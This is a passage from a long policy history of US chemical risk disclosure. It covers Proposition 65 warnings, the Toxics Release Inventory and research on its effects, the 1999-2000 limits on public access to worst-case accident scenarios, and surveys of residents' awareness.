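This is about 0.2 parts per billion, by the conversion in OEHHA's *Notice of Adoption of Revised Reference Exposure Levels for Benzene*. The reproductive level is 49 micrograms a day, which OEHHA's *Proposition 65 Maximum Allowable Daily Level (MADL) for Reproductive Toxicity for Benzene* (2001) derives from a study of mice. Dividing it by 20 gives 2.45 micrograms per cubic meter. The cancer threshold is lower, so it determines when the neighbors must get a warning.

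Suppose a chemical plant adds an average of 1.3 micrograms per cubic meter to the air at its fence, where the nearest houses are. That is twice the threshold of 0.65 micrograms, so the plant must warn the people there. The map must also include any homes farther away where the plant adds more than the threshold. If 5,000 people breathed the 1.3 micrograms for 70 years, the state's method would predict 0.1 extra cancer cases among them, so a resident who fully understood the warning could reasonably decide to do nothing.

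A plant that added 65 micrograms could use the same words, although its neighbors would face an estimated lifetime risk of one in 1,000, which is fifty times higher. They could not learn this from the standard text.

The calculation also counts only what each business adds. If three plants each add 0.5 micrograms, nearby residents breathe 1.5, more than twice the threshold, but no plant has to warn them. The rule makes sense for assigning responsibility, since a company can't control another company's emissions, but it leaves a serious gap for residents, whose risk depends on the total.

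### Plaintiffs who share the penalty

The attorney general, district attorneys and the attorneys of the largest cities can enforce Proposition 65. Any person acting "in the public interest" can also enforce it, even if they don't live near the source and haven't breathed the chemical. Haffner attributes this provision to industry's poor compliance record and government's limited resources.

A private plaintiff must give the business and public prosecutors 60 days' notice before suing, and can then sue if no prosecutor is already diligently pursuing the violation. If the claim concerns a missing warning, the notice must include a certificate that someone with relevant expertise has reviewed the facts and that the case has merit. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1583* (2017) changed the rules on the factual basis for that certificate.

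A court can impose a penalty of up to $2,500 a day for each violation. The plaintiff receives 25 percent, and the rest goes to a state fund for administering the law. In *Steel Co.*, by contrast, the Chicago group would have received none of the penalty, and the company had already ended its violation by filing its overdue forms. Under Proposition 65, a business that "has violated" the law is liable, so posting a sign after a notice does not normally cancel the penalty for earlier days.

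The plaintiff's share gives plaintiffs a reason to look for violations that prosecutors would miss, but it also lets them profit from settlements that do little for the people exposed. The Assembly's analysis describes a 2024 settlement with the seafood company Bumble Bee. The attorney general objected that it would let mercury exposure increase without any warning to consumers, and the court approved it anyway. AB 2577, as amended in March 2026, would require settlements over missing warnings to either reduce the exposure or provide the warning.

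### Why businesses warn when in doubt

In an ordinary lawsuit, the plaintiff must prove that an exposure was dangerous. Proposition 65 puts the burden on the business instead. As the California Court of Appeal (2011) explained, a business that exposes the public to a listed carcinogen must warn unless it can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. Haffner gives the main arguments for this rule: companies know most about the chemicals they use, and they should bear the burden of uncertainty instead of the public. But proving that an exposure is low can be expensive, even when it is low. The plant in the benzene example would have to separate its own contribution from that of traffic and other factories, which it could not do with a single monitor at the fence.

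According to the California Apartment Association (2014), landlords whose buildings might contain a listed chemical could do nothing and wait for a notice of violation, post a warning, or pay for tests and perhaps for a study of how much exposure was too much. Their lawyers advised them to post a warning.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a sign costs $200 and an exposure study costs $20,000. A landlord who is certain that the exposure is below the threshold would still need the study to win a lawsuit. If the chance of being sued is above 1 percent, the expected cost of the study is more than the price of the sign. The law also allows a penalty of up to $912,500 for one violation lasting a year, of which the plaintiff would receive $228,125. Courts must consider the seriousness of the violation and the landlord's good faith, so the actual penalty may be far lower, but a cautious landlord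 has little reason to go without a sign.

The law does not penalize unnecessary warnings. OEHHA acknowledged in 2023 that some businesses were using short product warnings to avoid litigation over exposures that did not or could not occur. Unnecessary signs and labels make it harder for the public to tell which warnings matter.

The incentive is weaker for a plant that would have to warn a whole neighborhood. Sending a map to every household four times a year costs more than posting a sign, and it may bring angry residents to the next public meeting. Such a plant has more reason to pay for the study or to cut its emissions until it no longer has to warn anyone.

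## 1989 onward: what happened when release figures were published

A business can avoid the duty to warn under Proposition 65 by cutting an exposure below a set level. The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) offers no similar exemption, because a plant's duty to report depends on how much of a chemical it handles, regardless of how much it releases. Reported releases still fell 46 percent over the program's first 11 years, according to *The Benefits and Costs of Environmental Information Disclosure* (Beierle 2003). The drop surprised many people, because expectations for the inventory had been low and EPA had considered it separate from its main work of setting and enforcing emission limits. The agency later called the TRI "one of the most effective environmental programs ever legislated by Congress".

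The fall in reported releases is the best-known evidence that disclosure can reduce a hazard at its source without setting limits on it. But nobody tracked toxic releases nationally before 1987, so researchers have no earlier trend to compare it with. They also have to separate real reductions from changes in bookkeeping, and the effect of publicity from that of ordinary regulation.

### The first figures

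EPA published the first figures, which covered 1987, on June 19, 1989. People could look them up through a local library's connection to an online database or ask EPA for a free printed copy (Oberholzer-Gee and Mitsunari 2003, *Information Regulation*). The next day the Philadelphia Inquirer named the important polluters in Pennsylvania. Bui and Mayer (2003), in *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, counted more than 430 reports in major newspapers between 1988 and 1995. They think households learned about releases mainly from the media rather than from the data.

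Their totals for the first six years are as follows.

| Year | United States (billion pounds) | Massachusetts (million pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 16.3 | 50.0 |
| 1988 | 5.7 | 31.8 |
| 1989 | 4.4 | 26.4 |
| 1990 | 3.8 | 22.2 |
| 1991 | 3.5 | 18.1 |
| 1992 | 3.3 | 15.4 |

Total reported releases nationwide fell by 80 percent from 1987 to 1992, but by only 42 percent from 1988 to 1992. The 1988 baseline is safer because researchers widely accept that the 1987 reports are unreliable, according to *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005).

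### Reductions on paper

Some of the later decline also came from a change in accounting. In 1989 EPA told companies that released ammonium sulfate to report only the ammonia in it. Reported releases of ammonium sulfate then dropped by 586.7 million pounds, although ammonia releases rose by an estimated 40 million. Dudley, a critic of the program, uses this case in *It is Time to Reevaluate the Toxic Release Inventory* to argue that year-to-year changes reveal little about what plants did. Dudley also cites EPA's own review of the changes between 1989 and 1990, which attributed 67 percent of the reported decreases and 82 percent of the reported increases to new estimation methods and "other factors." That leaves about a third of the decreases for physical changes at the plants. Because the same factors also accounted for increases, they did not always make industry look better.

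Companies could change how they calculated releases because the law accepts estimates. When EPA checked a sample of the 1987 reports, 16 percent of the reported releases were wrong by more than a factor of ten. The errors largely canceled out, and the agency judged the national total surprisingly accurate, but that is little help to someone who wants to know about one plant.

A 2018 draft of *Toxic Assets*, by Moulton, Sanders and Wentland, describes two checks of the reported figures that de Marchi and Hamilton published in 2006. One compared the reported reductions with readings from nearby air monitors, which often showed reductions of a different size. The other used Benford's law, which says that about 30 percent of the numbers in a natural set of data begin with 1 and that each higher first digit is rarer. Figures for some chemicals did not fit this pattern, and some looked as if they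 came from rules of thumb. This suggests guesswork but doesn't prove that anyone lied.

A company might also have exaggerated its first report so it could later announce a dramatic improvement. Bui and Mayer doubt that this explains the whole decline, because reported releases rose in more than a third of the Massachusetts ZIP codes they compared.

### What else could have reduced releases

Even a real reduction in releases may have had nothing to do with publicity. American industry was already using fewer chemicals for each dollar of output. Dudley cites estimates that one percent of economic growth raised demand for industrial chemicals by 2.9 percent in the 1960s, but only 1.0 percent in the 1980s and 0.7 percent in the 1990s.

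Bui tested whether existing government limits on ordinary air pollutants, such as sulfur and nitrogen oxides, helped explain the drop in toxic releases at oil refineries, which reported some of the largest reductions. Refineries suit the question because they cannot easily replace a listed chemical with an unlisted one. Bui linked their TRI reports to census data on production and spending, and to their emissions of the ordinary pollutants. Refineries that spent more on controlling those pollutants also released fewer toxic chemicals, and stricter local air rules affected toxic releases. Bui concluded that disclosure may have contributed, but much of the improvement was a by-product of conventional regulation.

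The result covers one industry, and a plant that makes paint or furniture may have had more freedom to change its ingredients. Still, it shows why the 46 percent figure can't be used to measure what disclosure achieved.

### What investors did

If publicity worked, it should have changed the behavior of people who saw the figures. Investors are the easiest to observe. In an *event study*, researchers compare how a company's shares moved when news came out with how they would normally have moved, given the rest of the market. The difference is the *abnormal return*.

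Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, applied this method to the June 1989 publication. Journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher pollution figures, and the companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day of publication. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most that day later cut their emissions more than others in the same industry.

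This is some of the most direct evidence that disclosure changed what companies did, but other explanations are possible. A company with surprisingly high figures may also have had more waste that was cheap to eliminate, or may already have been under pressure from a state regulator. Companies also responded partly by moving waste instead of reducing it. Khanna and colleagues (1998), in a study of the chemical industry summarized by Bui, found that companies sent more waste off site after investors reacted, whether well or badly, but only those with a bad reaction also cut their on-site releases.

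Bui also raises a statistical objection to the share-price studies. Every company's figures came out on the same day. If a fall in the price of crude had lowered oil shares that day, every oil company would have shown a loss, and an analyst who treated fifty companies as independent pieces of evidence would have been far too confident that pollution was the cause. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant losses among petroleum companies, and those that reported to the TRI looked much like those that didn't. This weakens the earlier results but doesn't overturn them for other industries. A later event study, *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013), compared three highly polluting industries and found that investors reacted differently in each.

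### What home buyers did

Unlike share prices, house prices can show to some extent whether a plant's neighbors noticed the published figures, because a buyer who learns that the plant releases more than they thought should offer less for a house beside it.

Bui and Mayer looked for an effect on house prices in 247 Massachusetts ZIP codes. They used repeat-sales indexes, which follow the prices of the same houses from one sale to the next, so changes in the mix of houses sold don't distort the result. In the year after the first publication, an extra 408,521 pounds of reported releases was associated with a price drop of 0.095 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. Later reductions in releases didn't noticeably raise prices either. Bui and Mayer could rule out a gain of more than about half a percent from a large reduction. The results were similar where newspaper readership was high.

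Data that followed each place in Massachusetts over time showed no connection between releases and house prices. In 1990 alone, houses were cheaper in places with more releases, but that comparison is misleading because plants tend to stand in poorer areas, where houses cost less for many reasons.

Oberholzer-Gee and Mitsunari studied a smaller area, using 40,863 home sales in five counties around Philadelphia from the year before the first publication and the year after. They drew rings a quarter of a mile apart around each home and added up the toxic air emissions in each ring. After publication, the relationship between emissions and prices changed for plants between a quarter and half a mile away. It did not change detectably for closer plants, perhaps because people living beside a plant already knew about it. Emissions more than a mile away made no difference to prices before or after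 publication.

Moulton and colleagues conclude in their draft that home buyers had underestimated the pollution and came to see it as riskier. Their evidence is mixed. Predicted home prices fell slightly after the release figures were published, but the price penalty for each additional pound released nearby became smaller rather than larger. They also note that the general fall in prices might reflect the housing market at the time.

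Later studies found clearer effects when a rule change exposed plants that had been operating without reporting. *Do environmental right-to-know laws affect markets?* (Mastromonaco, 2015) used a 2001 change that required many more plants to report lead. Because these plants were already operating, only the public information about them was new. Home prices within about a mile of the newly listed plants fell by up to 11 percent compared with prices elsewhere.

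The published version of *Toxic Assets* (Moulton, Sanders and Wentland, 2024) studies house prices after power plants, mines and other industries were added to the Toxics Release Inventory. The first figures for these industries came out in 2000. After news coverage of the figures, prices fell only within half a mile of plants that reported releasing more than 100 tons.

The studies disagree partly because they measured house prices at different distances from plants. An average for a whole ZIP code can hide a drop on the few streets nearest a plant. The size of the surprise also matters. Moving house is expensive, so buyers may ignore small surprises and react only to large ones. In the Massachusetts ZIP codes with any releases, the first reports averaged about 218,000 pounds, whereas the draft of *Toxic Assets* gives an average of almost 2 million pounds for the areas affected in 2000.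 By 2000, buyers could also find the figures on the internet and compare them with a decade of earlier reports.

The 11 percent estimate still seems high compared with the effect of plants themselves on home prices. Currie, Davis and colleagues, in *Do Housing Prices Reflect Environmental Health Risks?*, studied 1,600 openings and closings of plants that emit toxic pollutants. Home values within a mile fell by 1.5 percent when a plant opened and rose by the same amount when one closed. A listing could reasonably have a larger effect if it revealed something as frightening as lead, but buyers might also have overreacted. A fall in prices shows that the news reached the market, but buyers may still have misjudged the danger.

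A drop in house prices also takes money from people who already own homes near the plant, while the company loses nothing and might even buy land for expansion more cheaply. Lower prices can therefore show that people learned something from the release figures without giving the company any reason to change.

### From a table to a decision

Bui and Mayer found that reductions in releases in Massachusetts were unrelated to education, voter registration or newspaper readership, and were largest where releases had been highest. If residents had forced companies to cut emissions, releases should have fallen most where people were best placed to organize. Oberholzer-Gee and Mitsunari mention more than 40 cases, documented by EPA, in which people used right-to-know information to improve the environment, but these successes do not explain a national decline.

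Intermediaries better explain why companies cut their releases. Gray (2000), in *Environmental Data on the Internet*, describes the usual sequence from an industry lawyer's point of view. A company files its estimates, and EPA puts them in the database. A campaign group downloads them, ranks the plants by pounds released and sends out a press release naming the country's ten worst polluters. The company fears a fall in its share price and the loss of customers, so it decides to cut its releases. Gray disapproves of this pressure but accepts that it works.

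Managers could also react to the figures before anyone else did. Beierle notes that collecting the figures can reveal ways to improve, and that some programs require top managers to sign the reports for that reason. A plant manager who adds up a year's leaks for the first time may find that the company is buying solvent that escapes into the air.

Government officials may have been the most important readers of the published figures. Bui found that refineries released less per unit of output in states that had set their own goals for reducing toxic releases, and concluded that if disclosure reduced releases, it most likely did so through state and local governments' use of the data. EPA staff also used the inventory to help strengthen the toxic air pollution rules in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. The effects of disclosure and regulation are therefore hard to separate, since some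 of the reductions that came from new limits might not have happened without the published figures as evidence for those limits.

A drawback of relying on intermediaries is that companies respond to whatever the intermediaries choose to rank. For most of the inventory's history, that has been the number of pounds released.

### Why pounds are a poor measure of danger

Suppose that plant A releases 200,000 pounds a year of a mild solvent into the air, and plant B releases 4,000 pounds of a potent carcinogen. A newspaper that ranked them by pounds would put A far ahead. To compare the danger, analysts multiply the pounds by a *toxicity weight*, a number for how harmful each chemical is at a given dose. With invented weights of 1 for the solvent and 500 for the carcinogen, the scores are:

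Plant A: 200,000 × 1 = 200,000

Plant B: 4,000 × 500 = 2,000,000

If the two chemicals spread the same way and the same number of people live around each plant, B poses ten times the risk. Ranking by pounds also gives more credit to the smaller reduction in risk. Plant A could halve its releases and report a reduction of 100,000 pounds. B could eliminate its releases and report a reduction of only 4,000 pounds, even though its reduction would be twenty times as large by weighted score.

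Toxicity weights still leave out exposure. If twenty times as many people lived around plant A as around plant B, the total expected harm would be twice as high at A, even though each neighbor of B would still face ten times the risk. An official deciding where to send inspectors might start with A, but a family choosing between houses near the two plants should worry more about B.

The early Massachusetts figures show how much the choice of measure can matter. Between 1987 and 1992, total reported releases fell by 70 percent and releases of known carcinogens by 60 percent, but releases of chemicals known to harm reproduction or development fell by only 19 percent. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel similarly found that large firms reduced their overall emissions but did not significantly reduce the particularly harmful ones relative to smaller firms. The large firms may have cut whichever emissions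 were cheapest to cut, or whichever counted most in the rankings.

Publishing release figures can lead companies to waste money, as the case of phosphoric acid illustrates. It is an ingredient in fertilizer and soft drinks, and for years EPA named it among the ten toxic chemicals released in the largest quantities. According to Gray, producers spent millions of dollars reducing their discharges under pressure from journalists and campaigners. In 1990 the fertilizer industry asked EPA to remove phosphoric acid from the list of chemicals whose releases companies must report. EPA refused in 1998 because phosphoric acid feeds algae that use up the oxygen in water. A federal court rejected that reasoning in 1999 because the law requires the harm to come from a chemical's toxicity, and EPA then proposed to remove phosphoric acid from the list. The industry estimated that factories supplied less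 than 1 percent of the phosphates in American waters. If so, even large cuts would have done little about the algae.

Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp (2009), in *Information Disclosure Policy*, argue that the raw TRI data fail the public because people want to know the risk to their health, while the data are reported in pounds released. On this view, a state agency that converts the figures into something closer to risk gives residents the information they wanted. But the agency has to decide how toxic each chemical is and how far it spreads, which can introduce errors that were not in the raw figures.

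### The inventory in 2026

The rules for who must report to the inventory have come to depend more on toxicity. Around 2000, EPA lowered the thresholds for chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things, to 100 pounds for lead and a tenth of a gram for dioxins. But it continued to publish releases by weight. Dudley notes that the agency rejected a risk-based measure for dioxin-like compounds, while admitting that its preferred option would not let communities evaluate the potential risks.

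Congress took a similar approach to PFAS, a large family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals found in nonstick coatings and some firefighting foams. A defense law passed in December 2019 added 172 of them to the inventory with a reporting threshold of 100 pounds, and provided for others to be added automatically as EPA completed certain assessments. Companies could at first leave out PFAS present in mixtures at very low concentrations. EPA ended that exemption in 2023, so reported PFAS totals may later rise at plants that have changed nothing, and readers could easily mistake this for an increase in releases.

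EPA's estimates of cancer risk from air pollution came closer to answering residents' question. The agency had published them alongside its national air pollution data for more than two decades. *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* (Mulkey, 2026) describes how Darya Minovi, a researcher at the Union of Concerned Scientists, used the estimates. People living near plants that sterilize medical equipment wanted to know how much the plants' ethylene oxide, a potent carcinogen, added to their risk. Minovi's maps, published in 2023, showed that more than 14 million people lived within five miles of a facility that emitted the gas. They also marked 23 sterilization plants whose emissions EPA had linked to elevated cancer risk. Campaigners used the maps to press the government for tighter limits.

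In August 2026 Mulkey reported that EPA had left the cancer estimates out of its latest update, though the agency still released the raw pollution figures. A campaign group with enough expertise could try to calculate the risks itself, but it could no longer cite a current government estimate, and a company could more easily dispute the result.

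## 1990 to 2001: worst-case accident scenarios and the decision to keep them off the internet

The TRI covers chemicals that plants have already released, so residents can't use it to find out how far a gas cloud would travel if a tank burst. In 1990 Congress told the companies with the most dangerous chemicals to work that out and make the results public. Before EPA could post the results online, the FBI warned that terrorists could use them to choose targets. The government then had to weigh the safety benefit of telling residents about possible accidents against the risk of helping someone plan an attack.

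### What a risk management plan contains

Major accidents continued after 1986, and EPCRA has no provisions for preventing them. So in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, Congress required companies to handle extremely hazardous chemicals safely and told EPA to write prevention rules for the facilities that posed the greatest danger. In 1994 EPA listed the toxic and flammable substances the rules would cover, with a threshold quantity for each, and in 1996 it issued the main rule. The first risk management plans (RMPs) were due in June 1999, and about 15,000 facilities filed them.

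A risk management plan contains a prose summary, a five-year accident history, the facility's prevention and emergency programs, and its off-site consequence analysis. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), a rule on public access proposed by EPA and the Department of Justice, describes everything except the summary as mostly ticked boxes, numbers and yes-or-no answers. This format makes the plans easy to search and compare, which later became the main objection to posting them online.

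EPA chose not to order specific new safety measures in the 1996 rule. EPA's *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure* (2000) explains that the agency relied partly on publicity to make facilities take all reasonable steps against accidents. Many facilities already followed other safety rules or industry standards, so the analysis and the public plan might be the only significant new requirements for them. Restricting access to the analysis would therefore weaken one of the rule's main tools.

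### Two scenarios and a circle

An off-site consequence analysis covers two kinds of hypothetical accident. The *worst-case scenario* assumes a release of the largest amount held in a single tank or pipe. It also assumes very stable air and a wind of 1.5 meters per second, about walking pace, unless the company has data showing otherwise. In those conditions, gas mixes slowly with clean air, so it stays dangerous over a longer distance. The company may factor in barriers that work without power or an operator, such as a wall around the tank, but not equipment that needs either.

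An *alternative scenario* is a more likely accident, such as a hose failing during a delivery. The company chooses suitable conditions for it and may count all its safety equipment, so the distance is usually much shorter.

Each scenario produces a *distance to endpoint*, which is how far the gas, heat or blast would travel before it no longer threatened serious short-term harm. The company draws a circle with that radius around the facility, estimates how many people live inside it, and reports whether it includes places such as schools, hospitals and parks.

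Suppose the worst-case distance for a chlorine tank is 3 miles, in an area with 2,000 residents per square mile:

3.1416 × 3 × 3 = 28.27 square miles

28.27 × 2,000 = about 56,500 people

The company counts all 56,500 people in the circle because nobody knows in advance which way the wind will blow. A single accident would expose only some of them, since the wind would carry the gas in one direction. A plume that covered a 30-degree slice, or one-twelfth of the circle, would reach about 4,700 people.

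Small differences in distance can also change the number of people reported substantially, because the area grows with the square of the radius. If the distance were 2 miles instead of 3, the company would report about 25,100 people, less than half as many. An alternative scenario with a distance of half a mile would give about 1,600.

Neither scenario includes the likelihood of the accident, so the circle doesn't show the size of the risk. Two plants with identical tanks could report identical circles even if only one of them ever inspected its tank. A reader would need the rest of the plan, especially the accident history and the prevention program, to tell them apart.

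### The 1999 law

EPA designed the plans for electronic filing, and many members of a federal advisory committee recommended putting them online. The FBI and intelligence agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search for American targets without leaving a record. EPA agreed to post the plans without the four sections containing the scenarios. But recent amendments to the Freedom of Information Act might still have required the agency to release those sections electronically to anyone who asked.

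Congress responded on August 5, 1999, with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act. The law exempted the scenario sections from freedom-of-information requests for at least a year. In that time, the president had to assess how much posting them online would increase the risk of terrorism and other crime, and how much public disclosure would encourage companies to prevent accidents. He then had to issue rules that minimized the risk of both crime and accidents. The attorney general took on the first assessment and EPA the second.

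Officials could still tell residents what a plant's scenarios showed, but they could not hand out the scenario sections or EPA's database, or publish statewide or national rankings of named plants based on them. Willful violations could bring criminal penalties of up to $1 million a year. The ban kept the people with the complete data from ranking accident hazards the way campaigners had ranked TRI releases.

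Companies could still publish their own scenarios, and about 1,000 facilities notified EPA that they had done so. Almost every facility also had to summarize its scenarios at a public meeting or in a public notice by early February 2000. Early reports suggested that very few people attended the meetings, even when invited individually. Companies had more success when they took the information to places such as shopping malls.

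### The Justice Department's case

The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) concluded that the risk that terrorists would try to cause an industrial chemical release was "both real and credible." It concluded that posting the scenarios online would add to that risk by offering "one-stop shopping" for targets among the 15,000 facilities. The department was also concerned that people could read the scenarios online anonymously, whereas someone who has to contact a local committee or visit an office may leave a trace, which criminals usually try to avoid.

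This argument is an example of the *aggregation problem*, the concern that individually harmless facts help an attacker once they are gathered in one searchable place. Anyone can see a refinery from the road, and an engineer could estimate how far its gas would travel. Ranking every such facility in the country by the number of people its gas could reach would take far more work.

One critic replied that terrorists could use baseball schedules and stadium capacities in the same way. The Department of Justice and EPA answered in their final rule on access, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), that a chemical plant, unlike a stadium, is itself a potential weapon. The scenarios would also give an attacker the size of the affected area, the types of buildings in it, and the number of people there.

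No attack of this kind had yet succeeded in the United States. The department pointed to terrorists' growing interest in weapons of mass destruction, attacks on industrial plants abroad, and two domestic plots that the authorities had stopped in the previous two years. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies gives the example of a 1995 attack by Serbian forces on a fertilizer plant in Kutina, Croatia.

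These cases show that some people would attack a chemical plant, but not that they would use a federal database to choose one. Critics noted that the American criminals knew firsthand the plants they targeted. The department replied that it had cited those cases only to show that criminals in the country had considered such releases. Its claim that the scenarios would help an attacker depended on expert judgment about what information terrorists want. That judgment is plausible for a group that wants to kill as many people as possible and has no inside knowledge, but the department had no example of such a group using similar data.

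### EPA's case

EPA had much better evidence that accidents were a problem. Facilities that filed plans reported about 1,900 serious accidents between mid-1994 and mid-1999. The accidents killed 33 people, injured 8,300 and forced 221,000 to evacuate or take shelter. Almost 80 percent of the accidents happened at facilities already covered by a federal workplace standard meant to prevent them.

The evidence that disclosure would reduce accidents was weaker, because it came mainly from the fall in reported TRI releases, which had other possible causes. EPA found that facilities named in the press as the worst polluters had cut their releases more than others. But plants with unusually high releases may have had more to cut, or their releases may have been high only that year. EPA partly answered this objection by finding that even criticized facilities with fairly low releases had made larger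 cuts.

Industry commenters objected that TRI figures cover real releases, while the scenarios are hypothetical. This difference affects the incentive to improve, because a company can report lower releases every year while its worst-case distance may stay the same for decades. To shorten that distance, the company must usually store less, switch to a safer chemical or add a barrier, although changing its assumptions could also change the result.

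EPA had good evidence that convenience affects how many people look at data. Local emergency planning committees received about 3,500 requests a year for chemical records, roughly one per committee. Scorecard, a website run by the campaign group Environmental Defense, ranked polluters and explained the health effects of their chemicals. It drew more than half a million page views a month. The gap is too large to dismiss, even though one visitor can view many pages and few visitors may do anything afterward.

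Some benefits didn't require public access. Beierle's point that managers can learn from compiling their own figures applies here too, since a company must calculate its worst-case circle even if no outsider sees it. Some commenters suggested that companies had also cut their stocks of dangerous chemicals to stay below the filing threshold.

### What neither assessment could measure

EPA expected disclosure to reduce accidents significantly but wrote that it was "not possible to quantify the exact level." The Justice Department gave no figure for how much disclosure would raise the likelihood of an attack. Both agencies admitted in the final rule that they lacked the data to estimate how many lives would be saved or lost under each approach. The plans were only a year old, and the full set of scenarios had never been public.

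A rough calculation shows how much the balance of lives saved and lost depended on the missing figures. The accidents that EPA counted killed an average of 6.6 people a year. If posting the scenarios prevented a tenth of those deaths, it would save about two lives every three years. If an attack would kill 1,000 people, posting would cause more deaths than it prevented once it raised the yearly chance of an attack by more than about 1 in 1,500. Nobody knew whether the real increase would be ten times larger or ten times smaller than that. Counting injuries would strengthen the case for posting, and assuming a deadlier attack would weaken it.

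The agencies kept the worst-case scenarios off the internet for two reasons. An attack could do far more harm than an ordinary accident, and attackers could use the data immediately, while companies would need time to respond to public pressure. The second reason is weak, because both the risk of attack and the effect of public pressure could last for decades.

Some commenters wanted the government to make up for restricted access by requiring companies to secure their sites or reduce their stocks of dangerous chemicals, which could have protected residents from accidents and attacks. The agencies answered that the 1999 law called only for rules on distributing information, and that they had no time to consider broader requirements.

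### The compromise of August 2000

The final rule, which took effect on August 4, 2000, divided the scenario data roughly by how useful the Justice Department thought each part would be to an attacker.

| Information in a scenario | Risk of posting it, according to the Justice Department | Where the public can find it under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, number of residents, schools and similar places, map | Greatest | On paper in reading rooms |
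| Chemical, amount released, type of accident | Lower, but appreciable | On paper in reading rooms |
| Safety equipment | Least | Online |
| Wind, air stability, terrain, type of model | Not on its list of useful information | Online |

Someone reading the online data could therefore see the wind speed a company had assumed, but not how far its gas would travel. The restriction was also inconsistent, because the 1999 law did not cover the plans' prose summaries, which EPA had already posted. Some summaries included all the results, while others gave almost none.

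The Code of Federal Regulations' *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000) requires at least 50 federal reading rooms and lets each person see the scenarios for up to ten facilities anywhere in the country per calendar month. The agencies kept the monthly limit after one commenter suggested ten per year, and it was still in force in August 2026. Visitors must show government photo identification, sign in and certify that they have not exceeded the limit. They may take notes but may not photocopy or remove the pages.

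The limit doesn't apply to local facilities. Visitors who prove where they live or work may also see the scenarios for every facility in that emergency planning district, and for any facility outside the district whose circle extends into it. The agencies added this exception after criticism of their original proposal. A limit of ten would have covered all the facilities in 82 percent of the counties that had any, but residents of the most industrial counties would have needed several visits.

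The rule also encourages LEPCs and other local agencies to show people the local scenarios. Offering access is optional, and agencies that offer it don't have to check identification or limit how many facilities a person can look up. For people who don't want to travel, EPA set up an online system that indicates whether an address might lie inside at least one facility's circle, without naming the facility.

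At ten facilities a month, one person would need 125 years to read the scenarios for all 15,000. Because the limit applies to individuals, a group of 125 people could finish in a year, but they would have to copy everything by hand and leave their names on the sign-in sheets. The national limit makes it much harder for an attacker to compare targets, while the local exception still serves the people with the strongest claim to the facts, those who are exposed to a facility's hazards but don't use it. The limit also makes comparison harder for intermediaries such as reporters, who would need the same national data as an attacker to rank the country's most dangerous facilities.

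### Hardly anyone came

The government opened 55 reading rooms. It had expected 1,500 local committees to request the scenario data, but only about ten did so in the three years before 2006, according to EPA's 2006 *Statement Supporting the Renewal of Information Collection*. The few state and local agencies that offered public access told EPA that they had hardly any visitors. Fear of prosecution may have discouraged some officials, even though the law punished only willful violations. In 2000, EPA had already found many officials unwilling to obtain or discuss the data.

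In its 2016 statement, EPA assumed that about 300 people a year would visit the federal rooms. EPA's 2022 statement reports 76 visits from 2016 to 2018, down from 227 in the previous three years. EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* lists 36 visits from 2022 to 2024, fewer than one per room over the three years. EPA attributes part of the decline to a website outside the agency that publishes data from the plans.

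The need to travel and show identification probably discouraged visitors, but it can't be the only explanation. The online address check required neither, yet received only 1,245 inquiries in 2004 and 349 in 2019. Many people may not have known it existed, or may have found little use in an answer that didn't name the plant.

Most reading room visitors went to the one at EPA's headquarters in Washington, so many may have been researchers, lawyers or journalists rather than people living near the facilities. Even a few of them could have had an effect by publishing what they learned. The low attendance is consistent with EPA's warning in 2000 that people rarely ask for paper records, but we can't tell from it how many accidents, if any, online access would have prevented.

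### After September 2001

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, EPA also took down the parts of the plans it had posted on its website. These included accident histories and prevention programs, which the 1999 law had not restricted.

The government was slower to secure the plants themselves. Several bills in Congress would have required owners to reduce hazards and would have restricted access to dangerous chemicals or to information about the plants. But the 2002 law that created the Department of Homeland Security did not deal directly with security at chemical plants, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). If an owner voluntarily gave the department details of a facility's vulnerability, the law did exempt those details from freedom-of-information requests.

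In March 2003 GAO, the audit agency of Congress, reported that the federal government had not comprehensively assessed the chemical industry's vulnerability to terrorism. No agency tracked how far plants had improved their security. EPA believed the Clean Air Act might allow it to require improvements, but had not tried because it expected companies to challenge that reading in court.

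## From the 1990s to 2026: whether residents knew, understood and prepared

Few people visited the reading rooms that held the worst-case accident scenarios. Residents could learn about nearby chemicals more easily by looking up the TRI online, writing to their LEPC, or reading what companies sent them, but surveys suggest that most did none of these things. Even within a mile of a hazardous plant, most households did not know of any company in their community that handled dangerous chemicals.

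### Who had heard of the inventory

Atlas (2007), in *TRI to Communicate*, surveyed 1,292 people in two counties in three rounds. Very few could name the TRI or recognize its name when the interviewer mentioned it. When asked which local facilities used hazardous chemicals, almost nobody named one that reported to the TRI.

Vasu and Dimock appear to describe the same survey in *Evaluating the Dissemination and Impact of Toxics Release Inventory Data*, but give the number of respondents as 600. The survey covered Baltimore and Wake County, North Carolina, and ended in late 2001, when inventory figures had been published for more than a decade. The respondents' social status and closeness to reporting plants should have made them more likely than most people to know about the inventory. The few who did either followed environmental issues closely or had come across a plant in their own lives.

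A later poll found more awareness but very little use. Cunneen, Majani and colleagues (2012), in *Public Awareness and Use of the Toxics Release Inventory*, added questions about the TRI to a New York State survey. About 15 percent of respondents knew about it, 3 percent had visited its website and 1.5 percent had used the database. Actual awareness may be even lower, since people can easily tell a pollster that a government program sounds familiar.

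The same researchers interviewed people in and around Binghamton, New York, who might be expected to use TRI data, including officials, professors and leaders of environmental groups. Very few had heard of the TRI. One man could recount in detail the history of a 1979 chemical spill at a local IBM factory but didn't know about the TRI, which had years of figures on IBM's later releases. The researchers thought people could care about only so many problems at once, and most local environmental concern was about a dispute over gas drilling.

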